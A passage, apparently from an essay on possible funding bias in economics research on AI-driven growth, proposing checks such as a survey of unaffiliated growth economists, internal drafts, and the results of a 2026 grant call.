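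A survey of growth economists with no ties to effective altruism could test whether the authors' judgment was unusual. If these economists also gave semi-endogenous theory about a 75% chance of explaining recent growth, there would be little need to explain the authors' judgment by personal ties. If they gave it 40%, Trammell's worry would look much stronger. The survey should ask about the theory before it mentions AI, so that opinions about explosive growth don't affect the answers.

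Internal drafts and abandoned projects could show whether staff felt free to reach unwelcome conclusions. Published reports can't settle this, because they don't include the reports that nobody commissioned. Knowing when each author adopted the theory would also help. If an author preferred it before receiving any money from an AI risk funder, the funding probably didn't influence that preference, though the preference may have helped the author get funded.

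Applications for the 2026 call for proposals closed in August, and the grants will show whether economists who work on wages, taxes and development are willing to study transformative AI when a funder asks them to. If many are, the funders could probably have had more of this research earlier by asking.
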